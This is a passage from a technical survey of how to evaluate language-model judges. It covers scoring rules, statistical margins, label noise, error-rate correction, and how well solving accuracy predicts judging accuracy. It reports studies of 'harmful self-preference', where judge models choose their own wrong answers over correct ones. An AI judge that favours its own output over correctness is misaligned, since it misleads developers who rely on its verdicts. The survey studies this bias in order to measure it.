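Another measure is best-of-K. A model answers each question K times, the reward model selects the response with the highest score, and the result is the share of questions on which the selected response is right. This measure depends heavily on mistakes at the top of the ranking. Suppose 16 of 32 responses are right, and the reward model puts one wrong response above everything else but ranks the others perfectly. It orders 240 of the 256 pairs of right and wrong responses correctly, or 94%, but the response it selects is wrong. Best-of-K is the better measure for a developer who plans to use the reward model to select responses this way. A judge that only compares pairs can also be measured with best-of-K, but it needs some kind of tournament to produce a winner.

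### Figures that do not fit together

Because the scoring rule matters this much, a paper has to state the rule and use it to calculate its figures. Chen and colleagues published some figures that cannot all come from applying their stated formulas to a single set of verdicts.

When Qwen2.5-14B judged its own MATH500 responses against Gemma-2-2B's, its reported rates of legitimate and harmful self-preference were both 100%. The legitimate rate is the share of the judge's choices of its own response that were correct, so 100% means that Qwen never chose its own wrong response over a right one. The harmful rate is how often the judge chose its own response when only the other model was right, so 100% means that Qwen did so in every such pair. There must have been at least one such pair to calculate a percentage, so the two rates cannot both be true of the same verdicts.

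The figures for Qwen2.5-3B against Llama-3.2-1B have a similar problem. Qwen preferred its own response on 1.2% of the 500 problems, or 6 of them. Its harmful self-preference was 72.7%, and the smallest whole-number ratio that gives this percentage is 8 out of 11. Qwen would therefore have chosen its own wrong response at least 8 times, although it chose its own response only 6 times in total. Leaving ties out of the denominator would not resolve this, because the numerator is already too large.

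Judge accuracy is affected as well. For the same two models it was 50.2%, which requires at least 201 pairs and 101 correct verdicts. Qwen can have correctly chosen its own response in at most 6 pairs, so it must have correctly chosen Llama's in at least 95. Since it did so in only 27.3% of the pairs where Llama alone was right, there would have to be about 350 such pairs. It is not credible that Llama, a one-billion-parameter model, solved about 350 of the 500 problems and the larger Qwen model failed those same 350.

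All of this is arithmetic on the published tables, and the cause is unknown. Some tables may score each response order separately. A judge that nearly always picked the first response would then have an accuracy close to 50%, but under the combined rule it would almost never count as preferring its own response. This would explain the results for Qwen2.5-3B but not those for Qwen2.5-14B, because a judge that chooses its own response every time when the orders are scored separately also does so under the combined rule.

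The strongest judges seem less affected. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response to Llama-3.2-1B's on 73.2% of problems, which is easily compatible with its accuracy of 98.0%. For weak judges, an accuracy near 50% may hide that most of their verdicts changed with the order of the responses. Readers who need exact numbers should check them against the newest version of the paper or recalculate them from the code.

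### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

A single verdict can be scored in more than one way. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues had the judge answer A, B or T (for a tie) and took the label to which the model gave the highest probability. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* but recorded the probability of each vote.

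If a judge gives its own response a 60% probability in every pair, counting labels gives a self-preference of 100%, while averaging probabilities gives 60%. The table compares the two studies' figures for how often judges preferred their own wrong response to a right one. The number of cases is from the second study.

| Judge and benchmark | Chen and colleagues | Roytburg and colleagues | Cases |
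|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 86.2% | 54.1% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 59.5% | 35.7% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MBPP+ | 53.6% | 25.8% | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 29.5% | 32.9% | 129 |

Besides probabilities, the method of averaging contributes to the gaps. Chen and colleagues' 86.2% is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. The 53.3% requires at least 15 pairs, whereas pairs in which a weak opponent beat Qwen2.5-72B were probably rare. If the five weaker opponents supplied two pairs each, Mistral-Small six and GPT-4o fifteen, pooling all 31 pairs would give 21 harmful choices, or 68%, with no change in any verdict.

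A plain average measures the judge's accuracy against a typical opponent, while a pooled figure measures it on a typical pair. The pooled figure is much less sensitive to opponents with only one or two pairs. Either is defensible if the researchers also publish the counts.

### How much chance contributes

With few pairs, an accuracy figure can be far off simply because of which questions happened to be in the set. If a judge's true accuracy is a and it judges N independent pairs, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

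√(a(1 − a)/N),

and the measured figure will usually fall within about two standard errors of a. For 20 pairs and a rate near 54%, this gives a margin of about 22 percentage points either way. That is the right order of magnitude for Roytburg and colleagues' figure for Qwen2.5-72B, although averaging probabilities varies somewhat less than counting verdicts. The true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. By contrast, the margin for the 72 MBPP+ cases is about 10 points, so chance in that sample is unlikely to explain a gap of 28.

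JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which gives a narrower margin of about 4 points for a judge that scores 80%. On the 42 coding pairs alone, the margin is 12 points, which is too wide to rank judges with similar scores.

Two judges tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest, because a pair that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference. Suppose one judge gets 280 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right and another gets 266, a lead of 4 percentage points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives the lead a margin of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the judges disagree on only 40 pairs, and the better one is right on 27 of them. The margin on the lead is then

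1.96 × √(40 − 14²/350) / 350,

or about 3.5 points, and the lead is probably real. Researchers can only do this calculation if they keep the verdict on every pair.

The formulas assume that pairs are independent, but in many test sets they are not. In Chen and colleagues' design, one of the judge's responses can appear in seven pairs. PPE draws five pairs from each prompt, and a judge that misreads the question may get all five wrong. If the correlation between results on the same prompt is ρ, using five pairs per prompt multiplies the variance by 1 + 4ρ. With ρ = 0.5, PPE's maximum of 2,560 pairs per benchmark would give about the same precision as 850 independent pairs.

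A common remedy is the bootstrap, in which a researcher draws many random samples from the data, recalculates the score on each and measures how much the scores vary. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) resamples in units that match the design of the evaluation. For PPE, that would mean drawing whole prompts instead of individual pairs.

### What wrong labels do to the score

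More pairs reduce the effect of chance but do nothing about errors in the answer key. Suppose a share e of the pairs have their labels reversed, so that the response marked right is actually wrong. A judge with true accuracy a, which always chooses one of the two responses, scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and so is the label. Its measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

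With a = 0.95 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, whereas a perfect judge would score 0.95. The judge is wrong on 5% of pairs but appears wrong on 9.5%, and half of those apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key.

Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of weak judges less than that of strong ones, and at a = 0.5 the measured accuracy is still 50%. Wrong labels therefore multiply the differences between judges by 1 − 2e. Land and Bikel flagged 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. If all of those had reversed labels, a perfect judge would score 86% on the knowledge pairs, and a true gap of 10 points between two judges would shrink to about 7.

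When e is known, solving for a gives the true accuracy:

a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e).

This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. A judge that had memorised a faulty key would agree with its errors and get credit for them. Careful judges can lose credit for correct verdicts if the faulty questions are also the ones they read most closely.

The formula also doesn't account for pairs in which both responses are right but the checker marked one wrong because it missed an equivalent answer. A judge that correctly calls a tie on such a pair scores zero, while one that picks a response for its style has an even chance of matching the label. If 5% of pairs are of this kind and the judge is right on 95% of the others, it will score 90.3% by calling ties and 92.8% by choosing on style.

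### Correcting a judge's raw scores

A judge is most useful where no checker exists. Developers often have it mark single responses as correct or incorrect and report the share it marks correct as the tested model's accuracy. If they know the judge's error rates from questions with an answer key, they can use the same arithmetic to correct that share.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from medical statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q₁ be the share of right responses that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong responses that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge will accept a share

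p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of its responses. The first term is right responses accepted and the second is wrong responses let through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right responses and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it marks 60% of a model's responses correct, the corrected accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The raw score was 10 points too high because the judge accepts 30% of wrong responses.

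Lee and colleagues show that, with these error rates, the raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a raw score of only 84%. The raw score also understates progress, rising only 6 points for every 10 points of real improvement.

The correction comes at a cost in precision. The variance of the corrected figure is approximately

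[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²,

where n is the number of responses the judge marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right responses used to measure its error rates. In the example, suppose the judge marks 1,000 responses and its error rates come from 100 wrong and 100 right ones. The raw score of 60% appears to have a margin of only 3 points, which excludes the true value. The corrected 50% has a margin of about 10. Having the judge mark a million responses would only reduce that to 9, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the 200 labelled ones. Lee and colleagues reduce it a little further by labelling a small pilot sample and then collecting more of whichever kind of response, right or wrong, contributes more uncertainty.

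If people labelled 200 of the model's responses, chosen at random, and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points, compared with 10 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for judges on Chatbot Arena data and found that no judge was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate the lower variance, although stronger judges came closer. At present, the main reason to use the correction is that labels collected once can be reused to correct the judge's scores on many models and sets of questions, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

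### When the error rates do not carry over

According to Lee and colleagues, the judge must accept right responses and reject wrong ones at the same rates in the labelled data and the new data. The share of right responses may differ, so moving from a set where a model is right 80% of the time to one where it is right 40% of the time does not in itself invalidate the correction. In practice, though, wrong answers are probably harder to spot on questions that models find harder. In that case, q₀ falls along with θ and the correction fails.

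If the error rates vary with something measurable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and averaging the results. This works only for differences the researcher has thought to measure.

Fiedler examines the practice of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's responses and applying them to another's. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of right responses from either model, but it rejects 70% of A's wrong responses and 90% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more obvious. The raw scores are then 60% for A and 54% for B, so the better model looks worse. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 50% for A and 40% for B, which widens A's false lead from 6 points to 10.

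The widening comes from the denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by J removes the bias when the error rates are right, but magnifies any mismatch when they are wrong. The magnification is 1/J, which is about 1.7-fold at J = 0.6 and fivefold at J = 0.2.

Fiedler found differences of this kind in MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

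| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's responses | J on Qwen 2.5's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at marking Gemma 3's responses. Mistral Large's 0.09 is not clearly different from zero. Gemma 4's gap might come partly from favouring a model in its own family, but Mistral Large's gap is nearly as large, so the responses themselves are probably a large part of the cause. When the same error rates were used for both models, one of the biology comparisons gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

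Raw verdicts could also mislead. In mathematics, where the judges did better, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction. In Fiedler's simulations, though, correcting both models with shared error rates moved the comparison further from the truth when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

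Another method, PPI++, starts from the share of right responses in a labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing the judge's scores on the full set with its scores on the sample. It performed better in these simulations, although their conditions favoured methods that measure error rates for each model. It also needs labelled responses from every model under comparison, so it requires most of the labelling that reuse would avoid. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the share of right responses differs between the labelled sample and the new data. The choice therefore depends on whether that share or the judge's ability to tell right responses from wrong ones is more likely to change.

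Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting each value and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, using the same error rates for both models is unjustified. If it includes zero, using the same rates may still be unjustified, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. On MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, this comparison requires no human labelling, since the checker has already marked every model's responses.

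## How judging accuracy depends on the ability to solve the task

A developer choosing a judge usually knows how well each candidate model answers questions, because laboratories publish benchmark scores with every release, but is much less certain how well it judges. Chen and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a task is a good guide to its accuracy as a judge of that task. Across their eleven main judges, the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. A correlation of 1 would mean that the eleven points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that there is no linear trend.

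The sample is small, with only eleven models, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Treating the models as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from about 0.37 to 0.94 on MATH500, 0.19 to 0.92 on MMLU and 0.65 to 0.97 on MBPP+. Still, all three correlations are clearly positive. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model answers questions in a field before using it as a judge there, and sending each request to whichever model answers best.

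That advice assumes that the correlation reflects skill at judging. Part of it comes from how the researchers made the pairs.

### The part that is built in

Because every pair in this experiment contains the judge's own response, a judge that always picked itself would have a judge accuracy equal to the share of differing pairs in which its response was the right one. If it answers a share t of the questions correctly, its opponent answers a share g, and their errors are unrelated, that share is

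t(1 − g) / [t(1 − g) + g(1 − t)].

If the opponent solves half the questions, this simplifies to t. Judge accuracy would then equal task accuracy, so the correlation between the two across a group of such judges would be 1, even though none of them had judged any answers.

Real judges read the responses, but the same arithmetic affects their scores. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had a judge accuracy of 93.9% when its opponent was Llama-3.2-1B and 42.1% when its opponent was GPT-4o, with the same prompt and programming tasks. The published rates of self-preference suggest that Qwen's program was the right one in about 95% of the pairs with Llama and in half or fewer of those with GPT-4o. This estimate is rough because the rates are not exactly consistent with each other, but it means that Qwen's accuracy would have dropped by a similar amount if it had always chosen its own program. The pairs with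 GPT-4o were probably also harder to judge.

Comparing Qwen models of different sizes makes the effect easier to see.

| Judge | MMLU, against Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU, against GPT-4o | MBPP+, against Llama-3.2-1B | MBPP+, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% | 74.8% | 86.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0% | 64.6% | 88.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 64.5% | 93.1% | 56.3% |
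| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 60.4% | 93.9% | 42.1% |

Larger models look like better judges against the weak opponent but worse ones against GPT-4o. The 3B model is an exception, scoring between 42% and 52% in all four columns. A small model paired with GPT-4o is usually the one that made the mistake, so it scores well by deferring. A larger model is right more often, so it also has to recognise when its own answer is correct. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same effect on MMLU. It averaged 55.9% over the seven opponents, far behind Qwen2.5-72B's 78.1%, but against GPT-4o it scored 75.6% to Qwen's 60.4%.

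Most of the seven opponents are small or old, which favours judges that are good at solving the tasks. If all seven had been as strong as GPT-4o, the correlations on MMLU and MBPP+ would have been weaker and might have turned negative. On MATH500, the larger Qwen models judged more accurately even against GPT-4o, with accuracy rising from 60.6% to 76.4%. But Qwen2.5-72B is good at mathematics, and by the same kind of estimate its own response was right in about 80% of those pairs, so it would have scored slightly higher by always choosing its own response.

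One way to remove the effect is to score the judge separately on the pairs where its own response was right and the pairs where it was wrong, then average the two scores. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong response in 86.2% of the pairs where only the opponent was right, so it chose the right one in at most 13.8%. Even if it judged all the other pairs correctly, its average would be at most 57%, compared with a published judge accuracy of 92.4%. Some of these rates are based on only a few pairs, but the difference is large enough to matter.

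### Pairs that somebody else wrote

A fairer test uses responses that the judges did not write. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the questions behind JudgeBench, then compared how well they answered with how well they judged pairs of GPT-4o responses to the same questions.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All 350: solving | All 350: judging |
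|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

(The published table has Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning the other way round. With 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions, those percentages are only possible if the two are swapped.)

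The overall scores for solving and judging are almost equal, but they are on different scales. A model that guesses the answer to an open mathematics problem will score about zero, whereas a judge can get 25% to 50% of pairs right without any skill. A judging score of 57% therefore takes less ability than a solving score of 57%. The best solver in the table was also the best judge, and the worst solver was the worst judge, but with only four models this is weak evidence that the two abilities are related.

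All four models judged mathematics at least slightly better than they solved it, although for Llama the gap is a single question, and all four judged code much worse than they wrote it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of pairs. As on MBPP+, a faulty program may fail only on inputs that the judge never sees. A developer who chose a code judge by its programming score would badly overestimate its judging accuracy.

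*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of twelve models, all derived from the Qwen family, on response pairs from three parts of PPE. Each model solved the questions and judged the responses, none of which were written by the twelve models. The correlation between solving and judging accuracy, calculated from the paper's published figures, is 0.93 on MMLU-Pro, 0.91 on MATH and 0.58 on GPQA. So better solvers are better judges, at least within this family, even when they judge responses they didn't write. The correlation is weaker on GPQA, which was hard for most of the models.

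*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar pattern in decision models, which choose among fixed options and give each a probability without writing text. Across twelve of these models, accuracy as a judge on three benchmarks correlated at 0.96 with scores on a general leaderboard that contains no judging tasks. The correlation falls to 0.89 without one family of small models.

### Solving a question and misjudging it

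These correlations are between averages over many questions, so they do not show that a judge will be right about a particular question because it can solve that question.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly. It then judged two responses, one that reached 10 and another that also found f(8) = 2 but wrongly halved the x-coordinate 4, which gave the point (2, 2) and the answer 4. It praised the incorrect response and marked the correct one as a mistake.

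The twelve models misjudged between 13.9% and 37.3% of the questions they had solved, averaged over the three benchmarks. Sun and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap. Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which count as solved even though the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.0% of the four-option GPQA questions correctly, and random guessing would get 25%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, about 70% of its correct answers were lucky, which would help explain why it judged those questions little better than chance.

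The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each model judged correctly on the questions it had failed to solve. Each cell in the table gives judge accuracy on solved questions, then on unsolved ones. The judges had to pick one of the two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66%, 57% | 66%, 68% | 56%, 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72%, 50% | 85%, 72% | 53%, 36% |
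| Qwen2.5-32B | 76%, 59% | 75%, 68% | 63%, 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83%, 60% | 93%, 94% | 76%, 42% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, judging accuracy depends heavily on whether the judge could answer the question itself. When it could not, even the strongest of the four models did only modestly better than guessing on MMLU-Pro and worse than guessing on GPQA, presumably because a judge with a wrong answer in mind favours a response that gives the same answer. On MATH the difference is smaller, and for two of the models it disappears. The strongest model's 94% accuracy on the MATH questions it couldn't solve is imprecise, because there were only about 45 of them, but the pattern is what one would expect if judges can catch errors in derivations they couldn't have completed themselves.

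Training experiments separate solving from judging more directly. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question before judging the responses to it. When they rewarded only correct solutions, the model's judging accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised it to 62.5%, and rewarding both raised it to 65.5%, so practice at solving improved judging only when the training also rewarded correct verdicts.

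Training a model specifically as a judge can raise its accuracy on JudgeBench, but doesn't guarantee a high score. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that the developer Skywork trained for judging scored 53.4%, up from 40.9% for the original. Most of the older specialised judges that Tan and colleagues tested scored below 41%, and one, PandaLM, scored 13.1%.

### Giving the judge an answer

If judges fail mainly on questions they can't answer, giving them the answer should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026), using questions that require expertise. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each response as correct or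 incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs in which one response had been marked correct and the other incorrect.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge had no reference, an answer it had written itself, or the human reference.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
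| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Giving the judges a human reference restores most of the lost agreement, which suggests that agreement dropped mainly because they didn't know the answer. Some drop would be expected anyway, because questions that a judge can't answer are likely to be harder in general. Self-preference may also account for some of it, because the judges' own responses were among those they compared.

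Having the judge write its own reference takes little effort, and it helps on questions the judge gets right. When the judge gets a question wrong, it compares responses against a wrong answer, and GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on such questions fell by almost half. Someone has to check the answers to know which questions the judge got right. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 they used and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

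Whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges averaged 0.69 when the judges had human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Checking a model's answers is therefore a reasonable substitute for writing references from scratch.

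By late 2026, a strong model could often supply the reference answer without a person checking it. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each JudgeBench question, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the fourteen scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. The smallest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. The decision models only had to compare answers, because GPT-5.6 had already solved the questions. The method is still useful because one reference can be used to check many responses. Choosing the best of 16 responses this way cost about half a cent per question with one of the decision models, compared with eight cents when GPT-5.6 reasoned about every response.

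References do not always help. On RewardBench 2, which has a wider mix of requests, they lowered the accuracy of several of the best decision models, including one that fell from 86.7% to 79.1%. Many of those requests probably have no single right answer to match. *AgentJudgeBench*, a collection of 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent must call software tools in the right order, also found that supplying the correct answer sometimes made judges less accurate. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the correct answers to GPQA questions, it still chose the wrong response about a quarter of the time, even though it only had to find the response that ended with the right option.

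### How good current judges are

JudgeBench has been in use long enough to show how quickly judges have improved. The scores below are from 2024 and early 2025.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
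| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

The last three rows show reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini appears twice, with different limits on how much it reasons. More reasoning added 20 points on the reasoning questions and 17 on coding, but fewer than 5 on knowledge.

In November 2026, Subramanian reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 70.1%. These figures average the two orders, so a judge earns half a point for a pair it gets right in only one order. The earlier figures gave no credit for such a pair. Under that older rule, Opus 5.5 would score between 89.4%, if its wrong verdicts all fell on different pairs, and 94.7%, if it was wrong in both orders on every pair it missed, which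 is still far above any judge from early 2025.

Judges have little room to improve on that. If every pair that Land and Bikel flagged as probably mislabelled had a reversed label, a perfect judge would score only about 90% to 92%. Opus 5.5 scored higher, so either some of the flagged labels are correct or Opus 5.5 makes some of the same mistakes as the answer key. JudgeBench can still identify a weak judge, but it can hardly distinguish between the best ones.

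The newer results also show that a model's solving ability depends on whether it can reason before answering. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could reason first, about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Published task scores usually come from models that were free to reason. If a developer then has such a model judge with a one-letter verdict, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the published score overstates how well the model can solve the task while judging.

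### Judges that fall behind

A judge stays the same while the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by training judges on responses from older, weaker models and testing them on responses from newer, stronger ones. Both responses in a pair came from the same model. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. On DeepScaleR, the older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%.

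The researchers trained three models in three different ways on older models' responses to DeepScaleR problems. All nine judges were less accurate on newer models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This was at least partly due to the training data, because judges trained on the newer responses did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. On the older responses, the judges trained on newer ones were at most 3.3 points less accurate than those trained on older ones, and sometimes more accurate. Developers can therefore retrain a judge when they replace the models it evaluates, with little loss of accuracy on older responses.

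The judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. Singh and colleagues tested them on fresh responses to questions from the training set and on questions they had never seen. Most judges were less accurate on the unseen questions, in one case by 10.2 points. The judges had apparently learned something about the particular training questions, perhaps the answers. This directly supports the worry about contamination on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+.

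These results are for judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, trained specifically to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines the same problem for general-purpose judges, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, when the software agents they assess change between versions.

### Choosing a judge by its task score

A high task score is a good reason to shortlist a model as a judge for the same kind of question, but it is less useful for choosing among the shortlisted models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap models matched human pass/fail verdicts about as often as frontier models did. But the test had only 200 proofs, too few to rule out a modest difference, and the frontier models' scores followed the human marks more closely. On the hard tasks in *AgentJudgeBench*, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82%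 when they had no correct answer to consult.

The score also has to come from questions as hard as the ones the judge will face. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 82% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and judged correctly 83% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the rest, for an overall judge accuracy of 79%. On harder questions, of which it could solve only 40%, the same two rates would give

0.4 × 83% + 0.6 × 60% = 69%,

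and both rates would probably fall as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that good task scores on checkable questions can justify trusting a judge in fields where human review is expensive. That is reasonable if the new questions are no harder for the judge than the old ones. Where they are harder, its task score gives too favourable a picture, and people may have no answer key that would reveal it.

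## Separating justified from unjustified self-preference

A model that judges its own work often chooses its own response. It is hard to tell whether that choice was fair when the question is open-ended. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated themselves more highly than people did. If the question has an answer key, a researcher can at least check whether the chosen response was right.

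Suppose a judge correctly answered "£8" to the question about twelve pens and prefers that response to another model's £8.04. Its self-preference is legitimate, but it would be harmful if the judge had answered £8.04 and preferred that to £8. The answer key doesn't show why a judge makes the harmful choice. The judge may favour its own writing, or it may have repeated its rounding mistake, in which case it would have preferred £8.04 whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues measured how often legitimate and harmful self-preference occur, and Roytburg and colleagues then tested how many of the harmful choices depend on who wrote the response.

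### Three measures

Take one judge and one opponent that have both answered N questions, and let S be the number of pairs in which the judge chooses its own response. Among the differing pairs, let r be the number in which it chooses its own response and is right to do so. Let W be the number in which only the opponent is right, and w the number of those in which the judge chooses its own response anyway. Then

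self-preference ratio = S/N,

legitimate ratio = r/(r + w),

harmful propensity = w/W.

Suppose the two models answer 500 questions and produce 100 differing pairs, and the judge's response is right in 80 of them. The judge chooses its own response in 76 of those 80 pairs and in 10 of the other 20. It also chooses its own in 114 of the 400 pairs where both models were right or both were wrong. Its self-preference ratio is 200/500, or 40%. Its legitimate ratio is 76/86, or 88%, and its harmful propensity is 10/20, or 50%. The last two figures don't add up to 100% because the legitimate ratio is a share of the differing pairs in which the judge chose its own response, while the harmful propensity is a share of those in which its response was wrong.

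Chen and colleagues calculated all three for each of the seven opponents and averaged the results.

| Judge | MATH500: self-preference | MATH500: legitimate | MATH500: harmful | MMLU: self-preference | MMLU: legitimate | MMLU: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 18.5% | 69.1% | 46.9% |
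| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |

Models that solve more questions choose their own responses more often. Across the eleven judges, the correlation between task accuracy and the self-preference ratio was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+. Most of these choices were right. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own response in a differing pair on MATH500, it was right 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour their own responses mostly because those responses are better.

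That is true of the choices, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a better response. As with judge accuracy, a strong judge can score well by always choosing its own response, especially against weak opponents. Doing so in the example above would give a legitimate ratio of 80%. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate ratio was still 87.2% on MATH500, but only 45.0% on MMLU and 40.0% on MBPP+.

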